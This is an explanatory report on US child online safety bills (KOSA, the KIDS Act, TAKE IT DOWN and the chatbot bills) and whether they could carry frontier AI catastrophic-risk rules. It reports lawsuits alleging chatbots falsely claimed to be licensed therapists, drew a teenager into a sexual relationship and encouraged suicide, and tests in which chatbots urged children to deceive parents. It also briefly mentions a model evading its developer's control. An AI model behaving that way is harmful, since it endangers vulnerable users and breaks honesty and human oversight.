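# Child online safety as a bipartisan vehicle for AI regulation in the United States

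## Child-safety law, catastrophic-risk law and how one could carry the other

Child online safety is the area of US law and policy that deals with harm to minors on websites, apps, games and, more recently, AI chatbots. It is one of the few technology subjects on which Republicans and Democrats regularly write bills together. In September 2026, House leaders of the two parties disagreed over whether Congress should regulate AI development at all. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (NPR, 2026) still identified protections for children as one possible area of common ground.

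Rules on catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or very large damage, have made less progress. Such harm could come through weapons, a cyberattack or loss of human control, for example. Efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that same month, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Child safety might therefore be a useful vehicle, meaning a bill or cause with enough support to pass, to which legislators can attach other provisions. Whether it can carry catastrophic-risk rules depends partly on how much the two kinds of law differ and partly on the rules of Congress.

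### What child online safety law regulates

A good federal example is the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which the House passed on June 29, 2026. According to White's *US House passes the KIDS Act*, it combines 14 proposals on social media, AI chatbots and parental controls. One of them is a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA); the Senate passed an earlier version in 2024. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) describes the current text.

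Much of that text concerns product design. A platform that knows a user is a minor would have to limit features that encourage compulsive use and let the minor opt out of personalised recommendations and restrict who can contact them. California's AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, goes further and bars platforms from giving under-16s autoplay, personalised feeds and other features the law deems addictive.

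The House version of KOSA would address content more narrowly, by requiring platforms to have reasonable policies against severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale of drugs, alcohol or gambling, and financial harm from deceptive practices. Another part of the KIDS Act would expand privacy protections for children's and teenagers' data. Parents would get tools to see a child's settings, restrict purchases, turn off direct messages and limit time on the platform.

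Age runs through all of this, because most of the duties begin only when a platform knows, or should have known, that a user is a minor. The KOSA text disclaims any requirement to verify ages. Some platforms might adopt age assurance anyway, to be sure of complying. (Age assurance is any method of finding out whether a user is a minor, from self-declaration to identity documents or face scans.)

The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that, under the First Amendment, courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to many laws that single out speech by its content, while some courts have found that certain limits on design features do not restrict speech at all. Drafters therefore have a reason to regulate autoplay and default settings rather than the content of posts.

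The newest branch of child-safety law covers companion chatbots, AI systems designed or used to simulate a personal, emotional or romantic relationship. California's SB 1119, also signed in September 2026, requires their operators to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls and undergo outside child-safety audits.

### What catastrophic-risk law regulates

Catastrophic-risk law applies to frontier models, the most capable AI models. Statutes usually define these by the computation used in training and the developer's revenue. Congress has passed no such law, but California and New York did in 2025, and Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a statute based on theirs (KPMG, 2026).

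AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

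CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that all nine call for developers to write a safety plan, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, adopt measures to reduce the risks and publish the plan, often with redactions. Most also protect whistleblowers, and many require developers to report serious incidents.

The states differ on outside checks. Illinois requires evaluation by a third party, while the final California and New York texts only require developers to disclose whether they used one. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but Newsom vetoed it. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. In June 2026, the federal government used export controls, a tool of trade law, to cut off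 access to two Anthropic models for non-US citizens.

Child-safety duties begin when a young person uses a product, while frontier duties begin when a developer trains a very large model, even if no one outside the company ever uses it. A legislator could therefore strengthen every protection in the KIDS Act without changing the rules for an unreleased model.

### How a bill moves through Congress

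A bill normally begins in a committee, whose chair decides which of the many referred bills get attention. At a meeting called a markup, members offer and vote on amendments, then decide by simple majority whether to send the bill to the full chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote, so getting one is a sign of support.

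In the House, most bills that reach the floor do so under "suspension of the rules". Under this procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* (2022), the Speaker decides who may make the motion, debate lasts 40 minutes, nobody may offer amendments from the floor, and passage takes two-thirds of those voting. The KIDS Act passed this way by 267 to 117, according to *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. With 384 members voting, the bill needed 256 votes.

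Adding frontier rules to such a package could lose it the votes it needs to pass, since this one would have failed if twelve supporters had switched sides. Because members cannot amend the bill on the floor, the frontier rules must be in the text when the motion is made, so committee leaders and the Speaker have to accept them beforehand. The House can also take up a bill under a special rule, which needs only a simple majority, but the majority party's leadership largely controls that process too, and amendments must normally stay on the bill's subject.

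The Senate has looser rules about subject matter, but passing a bill quickly is much harder there. It can do so by unanimous consent, but a single objection will block that route. A senator who tells the leader in advance that they will object has placed a "hold". Without consent, supporters generally need cloture, a vote to limit debate that requires three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators. The process takes several days. Before cloture, senators may usually propose amendments on unrelated topics, so they can try to attach one cause to another. Opponents can filibuster the amendment as well as the bill.

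Federal legislation will still need votes from both parties after the 2026 elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority for the Congress that starts in January 2027. Even a united Democratic caucus would be four votes short of cloture and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

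Sponsors who cannot get floor time for a bill try to attach it to must-pass legislation, which Congress is expected to enact whatever else happens. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes one such attempt by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Their bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. By mid-November 2026 it was in a manager's amendment, a package of changes put together by the senators steering the defence bill. Both chambers still have to agree on the same final text before it can become law.

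They also have to do it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, because a bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The KIDS Act will lapse then unless the Senate has agreed to it. A bill letting people sue over AI-generated intimate images of them, which the Senate passed in January 2026, will also lapse unless the House passes it, and the House had not taken it up as of November. Sponsors may reintroduce a lapsed bill, but any chamber that had passed it must vote on it again.

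### Four ways to carry another cause, and one way to displace it

The most direct method is a combined bill, which contains both child-protection duties and rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Members who want the child-protectionduties then have to vote for the whole bill. The KIDS Act shows that Congress will bundle many proposals, but all of its parts concern minors, so it is weak evidence that the same coalition would accept a chapter on biological weapons. Every addition also brings its own opponents, which is a serious problem where passage requires a two-thirds vote.

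Legislators can instead borrow a legal device from child-safety law. The Senate's KOSA contains a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and in principle a legislature could impose a similar duty on frontier model developers. Audits are a more modest example. The House KOSA text would require platforms to have a yearly independent audit, and Illinois requires outside evaluation of frontier developers. Auditing is common in regulation, so the resemblance does not prove that one requirement was copied from the other. But a child-safety law can make a device familiar to drafters, companies and courts before someone proposes it for frontier models.

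A third possibility is that the defense of state child-safety laws also protects existing frontier laws, with no new frontier rule needed. The frontier laws are state laws, so Congress could preempt them, meaning override them with federal law. "Floor" preemption sets a minimum and lets states keep stricter rules, as the KIDS Act would for child safety; "ceiling" preemption bars stricter rules. Supporters of state child-safety laws have a reason to oppose a broad ban on state AI regulation, and if they defeat it, the frontier laws survive too. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a group concerned with marriage and child welfare, told NPR that red states had led the way in holding technology companies accountable while Congress did little. But an exemption for child-safety laws would give such groups what they need and leave the frontier laws open to preemption.

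Last, parents' organisations, family-policy groups and legislators known for their work on children could back a separate frontier bill, bringing votes and a reputation that AI safety researchers lack. This is the easiest of the four to overstate. A senator who wants to keep AI companions away from children does not necessarily support testing unreleased models for weapons risks. Sponsoring, voting for or publicly endorsing the frontier bill itself would be evidence of support. Supporters also leave office. Durbin, one of the two senators behind the exploitation bill, retires in January 2027.

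Child safety can also displace rules on catastrophic risk. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. If such a deal covered the frontier statutes, they would be removed in exchange for child protections. Even without such a deal, floor time is scarce, and a Congress that has passed a chatbot bill for children may feel less pressure to pass anything else on AI.

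### A test for whether a provision bears on catastrophic risk

Bills in both fields use words like "safety", "risk" and "audit", so these labels are a poor guide to what a provision does. The table applies four more useful questions to a parental time limit from the House KIDS Act and to the published safety plan that SB 53 requires, along with the accompanying reporting duties.

| Question | Parental time limit | Published frontier safety plan |
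|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a model never offered to children or the public? | No. It applies to publicly available platforms with users they know to be minors. | Yes. It covers models that a developer uses only internally. |
| Does it require testing for weapons or loss of control? | No. | In part. The developer must assess such capabilities, against thresholds it sets itself. |
| Does it inform government? | No. Parents see the figures. | Yes. The state receives regular summaries of internal-use risks and reports of critical incidents. |
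| Can it stop a release? | No. | Not by official order. |

SB 53 gives officials information but no power to block a model they think is too dangerous. It does require a large developer to follow its own written plan, so a company that has promised to hold back a model above some danger threshold would break the law by releasing it. But the company wrote that promise and may change it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

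The questions also differ in importance. Those about unreleased models and testing for weapons or loss of control establish whether a provision addresses the danger at all, while those about notice to government and power over release establish how strong it is if it does. KOSA's yearly audit, for example, would inform government, because platforms would have to send the results to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency. But the results would cover safeguards for minors, parental tools and the handling of complaints, and an auditor could complete the audit without learning whether the company's newest model can help someone build a weapon.

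## The Kids Online Safety Act in the Senate and the House, 2022 to 2026

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has had more support than almost any other recent technology bill, but it is still not law. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it in February 2022. The Senate passed a version in 2024 and the House passed a much weaker one in 2026. The two chambers have never agreed on a single text, so any frontier AI rules attached to KOSA would have stalled with it.

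### How the coalition formed

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. According to one slide, Facebook's Instagram app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems. In October Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal, with Blackburn as its senior Republican. The two senators now had evidence that a company had studied a harm to its young users without telling the public, and they introduced KOSA four months later.

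Parents whose children had died did much of the lobbying. Maurine Molak, a Texan whose 16-year-old son David killed himself after cyberbullying, co-founded Parents SOS, a group for such families. In December 2024 she was on her 14th trip to Congress, according to The Verge's *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (2024). By August 2026 she had made more than 20. According to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*, bereaved parents played a pivotal role in that summer's House negotiations.

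The bill offered something to each party. Many Republicans wanted parents to have more authority over what their children do online, which KOSA's parental tools would give them. Many Democrats wanted to hold large companies accountable for how they design their products, which was the purpose of the duty of care. These priorities never split strictly by party, though. Blackburn, a Republican, has become the duty's most insistent defender, and she presents it as a matter of corporate accountability rather than parental rights.

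LGBTQ groups feared that conservative state attorneys general would use the bill's duty of care to suppress information about sexuality and gender. In February 2024, to keep the coalition together, the sponsors also took enforcement of the duty away from the states and left it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Several of the groups, including GLAAD, then dropped their opposition.

### The Senate vote of July 2024

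On July 30, 2024, the Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3. The text combined KOSA with COPPA 2.0, an update of the 1998 children's privacy law, under the name Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act. To save procedural steps, the Senate put the text into an unrelated bill that the House had already passed, about federal agencies' outdated reports.

The three senators who voted no were Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and the Republicans Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah. Wyden worried that a future administration could use the law to press companies to remove material on gay and transgender people or reproductive health, and to weaken encryption. Paul thought the duty was too vague because nobody can predict which speech will make a teenager anxious. He asked whether platforms would have to keep news about climate change from young people who worry about it.

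Similar objections persuaded the Republican leadership in the House. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved an amended KOSA in September 2024, but the leadership never scheduled a floor vote. Speaker Mike Johnson called the bill "overbroad" and, according to The Record, told an interviewer that Congress had to be sure a duty of care would not "open the door for violations of free speech". In December, Blackburn and Blumenthal published a revision they had negotiated with X, Elon Musk's social network, to answer the speech objections. Musk endorsed it, but Johnson did not change his mind, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

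The 91 Senate votes for KOSA show that almost every senator was willing to vote for child safety, including a broad duty on technology companies. But the House leadership could block the bill and anything attached to it without holding a vote, so the Senate count is a poor measure of whether KOSA could have carried other measures into law.

### How the House wrote its own version

House Republicans returned to the subject in late 2025 with 19 draft bills, including a new version of KOSA without the duty of care. Children and Screens' *Policy Update January 2026* (2026) notes that the House drafts were often narrower than their Senate counterparts. Zweifel-Keegan's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* explains that House negotiators feared a general duty would push platforms to censor lawful speech, so they replaced it with rules on particular design features and safeguards.

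Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, combined 12 of the proposals into the KIDS Act and introduced it on March 3, 2026. The committee approved it two days later on a party-line vote, as Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026) reports. Earlier child online safety legislation had won 91 votes in the Senate, but the committee's Democrats opposed this bill, mostly because of what it left out and what it would do to the states.

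The March version would have overridden state laws covering similar ground and protected only users whom a platform actually knew to be minors, or whose age it had wilfully disregarded. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, attacked it in *Oppose H.R. 7757* (2026) as a way to "gut stronger state policies" while attracting votes with uncontroversial research provisions. Trial lawyers had a financial interest because they earn money from suits against technology companies, but state attorneys general and child-safety groups also criticised the House text.

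Guthrie then negotiated with Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, suggests that Guthrie may have wanted Democratic votes in case industry lobbying turned some Republicans against the package, since their majority was very thin. Guthrie and Pallone published a compromise on June 22. It let states keep stricter laws and extended many of the duties to users the platform "should have known" were minors. It also added COPPA 2.0 and a register of data brokers that hold information about minors, which brought the number of proposals to 14.

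The bill's text changed again on June 26. Under the new version, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), platforms could no longer limit their harm-reduction policies to what was technically feasible. The revision also dropped language requiring verifiable parental consent for some safeguards and tools. The House passed the bill three days later, by 267 votes to 117.

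Pallone gained a lot from this negotiation, but not a duty of care. He also agreed to move quickly. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) that a week was too little time to study such a large package. She said she had understood what was in it only after doing her own analysis.

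Child-safety organisations were divided as well. Fifteen children's and medical groups wrote to the committee's leaders in support of the KIDS Act, while the National Center on Sexual Exploitation held a briefing for critics of the bill on the day of the vote. NetChoice, a technology trade group, preferred the House text to the Senate's but thought both violated the First Amendment.

### What the two texts would do

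The table compares the House-passed KIDS Act with the Senate's KOSA. The Senate column describes the bill as introduced in May 2025, except for the entry on chatbots.

| Subject | House: KIDS Act | Senate: KOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's obligation | Keep reasonable policies against a short list of harms, mostly crimes and scams | Use reasonable care in designing features to prevent a longer list of harms, including depression, anxiety and eating disorders |
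| When a user counts as a minor | The platform knows or should have known (for KOSA and some other parts) | The platform knows, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knows |
| Parental tools | Control settings, purchases, messages and time; strictest settings by default for under-13s | Control settings, purchases and time; on by default for under-13s |
| AI chatbots | A chapter of specific rules | Not in KOSA itself; the Commerce Committee approved chatbot legislation alongside it in August 2026 |
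| State laws | States may keep and pass stricter ones | States may keep and pass stricter ones |

The two bills would place very different obligations on platforms. Suppose a recommendation system keeps showing extreme dieting videos to a 14-year-old. Under the Senate bill, the platform would have to take reasonable care that the system's design did not contribute to eating disorders, and the FTC could sue if it failed. Eating disorders are not on the House list, so a platform could write policies that satisfied the House bill without mentioning them. The House bill would still give the teenager some protection by requiring minors' accounts to start with the most restrictive settings, including for personalised recommendations.

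The House and Senate were never far apart on parental tools, and the House bill is stricter in places. According to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would block private messaging for children under 13 and disappearing messages for teenagers under 17. Online games would have to require a parent's action before letting a minor communicate with other players. The House package also includes a measure requiring pornographic sites to verify ages.

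The KIDS Act regulates AI most directly in its chatbot chapter. According to Bernard, a chatbot talking with a minor could not claim to be a licensed professional. It would have to disclose at the start of a session, and whenever the user asked, that it was not a person. It would also have to give details of crisis hotlines and suggest a break after three hours. Providers would need policies against threats of violence, sexual exploitation, and drugs and gambling. Elsewhere the bill orders a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health.

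The chatbot requirements in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) would not apply to a frontier model before its release, because the June 22 text defines a chatbot as an AI system "marketed to and available for use by consumers". Once a company offered the model to consumers as a chatbot, it would have to give minors a hotline number and a reminder to take a break, but it would not have to test the model for weapons capabilities.

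The package is also less ambitious than its length suggests. Six of its 14 parts only order studies, reports or educational material, or set up a body to coordinate such work. Committees can add such provisions with little political risk because the provisions impose few duties on companies. A sponsor could probably add a study of catastrophic AI risk to such a package more easily than a requirement to test for it.

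### State powers and the preemption clause

Most of the KIDS Act's chapters have their own clause on state law. The clause for pornographic sites overrides a state law "only to the extent" that the law conflicts with the chapter, and it expressly allows states to give minors greater protection. It also preserves state privacy and data-security law, including law made by courts. During the House debate, Pallone described the whole package as a floor and said it was meant to leave states free to pass their own duties of care.

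Josh Golin, who directs the child-advocacy group Fairplay, told The Record that the change had resolved a "huge difference" between the chambers. Bereaved parents had pressed for it and won, even though the White House was then seeking federal preemption of state AI laws. Their success is good evidence that child-safety groups can defend state authority when they make it a condition of their support.

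Some critics thought the bill might still protect companies in court. Cantwell said it would let social media companies get cases thrown out, such as ones they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, told the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's briefing that companies could use it as a shield. A clause that preserves stricter state laws does not completely answer this worry, because even with a state's law in force, a company could argue that following the federal rules showed it had behaved reasonably. It is hard to predict how far a judge would accept that argument.

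The bill would also let state attorneys general sue under the federal act, but not while the FTC had a case pending against the same company. A weak FTC case could therefore delay state suits under the act.

State lawsuits were producing results while Congress argued. In August 2026, eight days after a trial began in California, 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia announced a settlement with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion while denying the allegations. It also accepted limits on teenagers' night-time access and daily use, more parental controls, age verification and an independent auditor. Several of these terms go as far as KOSA or further, though they bind only one company.

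The KIDS Act would probably not override state laws on frontier AI. Under one clause, the House bill would override only state laws that conflict with it, and California's SB 53 does not conflict with its rules about teenagers' accounts or chatbot disclosures. But if Congress passed the KIDS Act and then a general ban on state AI laws, the KIDS Act would not protect SB 53 from the ban. The parents who negotiated that clause wanted to protect state laws about children, and it limits only what the KIDS Act itself would override.

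### The Senate's answer

Blackburn, Blumenthal and Cantwell all opposed the House text before it passed. Blumenthal asked the House not to vote on it, partly because he thought lobbyists would exploit confusion between two bills with similar names. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported on the day of the vote that key senators gave the House bill little chance in its existing form.

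On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It was one of four child-safety measures the committee advanced that day, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Blackburn told the committee that the Senate would not accept the House version, which she called "toothless".

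The bill had 76 co-sponsors by the summer, well above the 60 votes that cloture usually needs. But John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would have had to find several days for debate shortly before an election, even though the House leadership had already rejected the bill in substance. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told The Record that Thune might prefer to avoid the process. Withrow opposes the duty of care, but supporters of the bill also expected it to struggle.

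Even so, the chambers were closer than they had been a year earlier. The House had accepted stricter state laws and no longer insisted on actual knowledge of a user's age. Only the duty of care still looked impossible to compromise on. Blackburn regarded a bill without one as worthless, while House leaders opposed including it because they expected it to cause lawsuits and free-speech problems.

Bundling can work against a bill, as it did with COPPA 2.0, the privacy half of the old Senate package. The Senate passed a version on its own in March 2026, and the House passed another in June as part of the KIDS Act. Both chambers had voted for stronger privacy rules for minors, but the House had tied its rules to a version of KOSA that leading senators would not accept, so agreement on privacy was not enough to send a bill to the president.

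In June, Durbin and Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, filed narrower bills as amendments to the defence policy act, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*. One was the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue companies that host images of it. By mid-November the Senate's package of changes to the defence bill included a Hawley–Durbin measure on the same subject. Mollenkamp did not list KOSA among the online-safety measures with a chance of being included. By early December there had been no reported Senate floor vote on KOSA, no merger with the KIDS Act and no sign of it in the defence bill.

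The new Congress may be easier for the bill's supporters. Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat, is due to become Speaker in January, as Lau and colleagues note, so Johnson will no longer decide whether KOSA gets a vote. But Pallone, the Democrat with the most influence over the House text so far, accepted a bill without a duty of care. Democrats could restore the duty, or they could decide it is safer to bring back a version that has already passed the House. Courts may also strike down parts of whatever Congress passes, regardless of who is Speaker.

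### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law

While KOSA stalled, Congress did pass one important online-safety law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent. This includes realistic images made with AI. The law also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The FTC enforces the removal rule, which took effect in May 2026. The law protects adults as well as children, but teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them were among its best-known advocates.

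Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, sponsored the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May.

The act requires much less judgment from platforms than KOSA does. A victim identifies an image and the platform takes it down, without having to work out how old its users are or predict whether a feed will make some of them depressed. Few people defend a right to post these images, although civil-liberties groups warned that someone could use false requests to remove lawful material. Because the law was not meant to replace state rules on such images, its sponsors avoided the fight over preemption that lost the KIDS Act every Democratic vote in committee.

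It also had unusually strong backing from Melania Trump, who campaigned for it, and from several large technology companies, so it is hard to tell how much its narrow scope contributed to its success. The Senate passed an earlier version with similar wording in December 2024, and negotiators added it to a year-end spending package, but the bill failed when that package collapsed. The Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act, another narrow bill, on suing over AI-generated intimate images, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November 2026.

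Narrowness seems to have helped, but a bill also needed support from the people who control the floor. KOSA's sponsors had public sympathy and a great many votes. They settled who would enforce the duty of care, and the House later accepted stricter state laws, but the chambers still could not agree on the duty itself or its effect on lawful speech. A frontier AI bill could run into a similar dispute over how broad a duty to impose. Under a requirement to prevent catastrophic misuse, a developer would have to foresee harm and decide what precautions are reasonable, much as a platform would under KOSA. A requirement to report a serious incident within a fixed number of days is closer to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because the duty begins with a particular event and officials can check whether the company met the deadline.

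## Bills on AI companion chatbots: the harms behind them and what they require

While the two chambers argued over KOSA, two Senate committees approved bills on AI chatbots in 2026 without a recorded vote against them. These bills regulate AI companies directly. The most demanding proposal, the SAFE KIDS Act, would require companies to assess a chatbot's risks before offering it to children and to undergo independent tests every year. In August the Commerce Committee's bills incorporated seven of its provisions, but the sponsor's list of them includes neither the risk assessments nor the independent tests.

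### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024. According to The Record, he had been spending several hours a day with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk with AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the product had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the bot had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, as Fox News reported.

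In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. She also treated the app as a product that could be defective, but only for claims about its design, not about the ideas expressed in it. The ruling encouraged other families to sue, but it is a weak precedent. Conway had to assume the allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court could consider the case.

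Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They alleged that ChatGPT, which their son first used for homework, became his confidant and then encouraged him to take his own life. They also alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to release the model before a competitor's. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. No court had ruled on the claims when senators introduced the first of the main chatbot bills that October.

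Setzer used a companion app and Raine used ChatGPT, a general assistant, which makes it hard to decide which chatbots a bill should cover. A bill limited to products sold as companions could miss ChatGPT, while one that covers every chatbot also applies to search tools and homework helpers and attracts more opposition.

The Raines' allegation that OpenAI shortened its testing is the claim in either lawsuit most relevant to frontier policy, because a company that rushes its tests before a release could miss many kinds of danger. But their suit seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for one death, and a court could decide it without addressing how developers should test for weapons risks.

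### The Senate hearing and the FTC inquiry

In August 2025 Reuters published an internal Meta policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. In response, according to Nguyen, Meyer and Levine's *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would hold them accountable for their decisions on child safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also wrote to OpenAI with "serious concerns" about ChatGPT.

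The FTC opened its inquiry in September by ordering seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character Technologies and Google's parent, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for effects on children and teenagers. The commission was using its power to gather information for a study, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

On September 16, Hawley's Judiciary subcommittee heard from three parents, a psychologist and a child-safety advocate. All five said that chatbots needed some form of safety testing, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Senator Richard Blumenthal compared the chatbots to a car without proper brakes whose maker blames the driver for the crash.

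The parents asked for different protections. Garcia wanted age verification that would keep under-18s off chatbots. Matthew Raine called parental controls the "very, very minimum" and said he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son. His request would have meant a safer product for everyone. The main federal bills mostly follow Garcia's approach and protect users because they are minors.

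### How many minors use companions, and what testers found

The most quoted figure on use comes from Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group. Its spring 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, a figure that PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) and many other articles repeat. About half used one at least a few times a month, and a third had used one for social interaction or emotional support.

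The survey also defined companions so loosely that some teenagers may have been thinking of general assistants such as ChatGPT. When the Pew Research Center asked about particular products that autumn, 64% of teenagers used some chatbot but only 9% used Character.AI. So regular use of dedicated companion apps is probably much less common than the 72% suggests, while use of general chatbots is very common.

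Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI in 2025. Adults using accounts registered to children talked with 50 characters for 50 hours and recorded 669 harmful interactions, including sexual approaches and encouragement to deceive parents. The testers chose the characters and steered the conversations, so the results show that the product could behave this way but not how often an ordinary child would encounter such behavior.

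Some evidence suggests that chatbots can also help young people. In a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 that RAND researchers published in November 2025, 13% had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, and more than nine in ten of those found it helpful. But users cannot always tell whether advice was good for them, and neither surveys nor tests of this kind can establish whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. The evidence behind the bills is mainly individual cases and the companies' own documents.

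### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026), the bill would ban companies from providing minors with AI companions that simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interaction. It would also require providers to verify users' ages and chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals.

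The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, after narrowing it. Roll Call reported that an amendment limited age verification to companion chatbots; the previous version had also covered general models. The amendment also softened a new crime, from offering a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors to knowingly providing one that engages minors in sexually explicit behaviour or coerces them to die by suicide. The earlier version would have given companies a stronger reason to look for this behaviour before a release, because the risk alone could have made them liable.

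Criminal fines could reach $100,000 per offence, according to K-12 Dive. Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that the US attorney general and state attorneys general could also seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. States could keep laws that are at least as protective.

It is unclear whether the bill would cover ChatGPT. The revised definition concerns systems that engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures" or present a persistent persona, and a general assistant like ChatGPT does respond when a teenager describes being lonely. The digital-rights group EFF considers the definition unclear at the margins. Its main objection is that a company facing this uncertainty and a $250,000 penalty might block minors from ordinary tools as well. EFF also points out that millions of Americans lack current government ID. That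 problem is hard to avoid in any ban on minors, because a company has to verify which users are adults.

The bill reached the Senate calendar on May 11, and Bill Sponsor, a legislative tracking site, lists no Senate vote since. Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House.

### The CHATBOT Act

Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, took a different approach in April 2026 with the CHATBOT Act, which would let minors use chatbots but give parents control. Children under 13 would need a "family account", which would be optional for teenagers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), teenagers without one would have their settings fixed at the most protective level, and any minor would need a parent's verifiable consent to open an account.

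Parents could limit hours of use, turn off notifications and rewards, and restrict the chatbot's memory. The introduced version would also let them see a full record of conversations. Companies could not use minors' personal data for targeted advertising, and they would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene material or materially assisting suicide. If a child or teenager appeared suicidal, the company would have to refer them to crisis services and notify a parent with a linked account.

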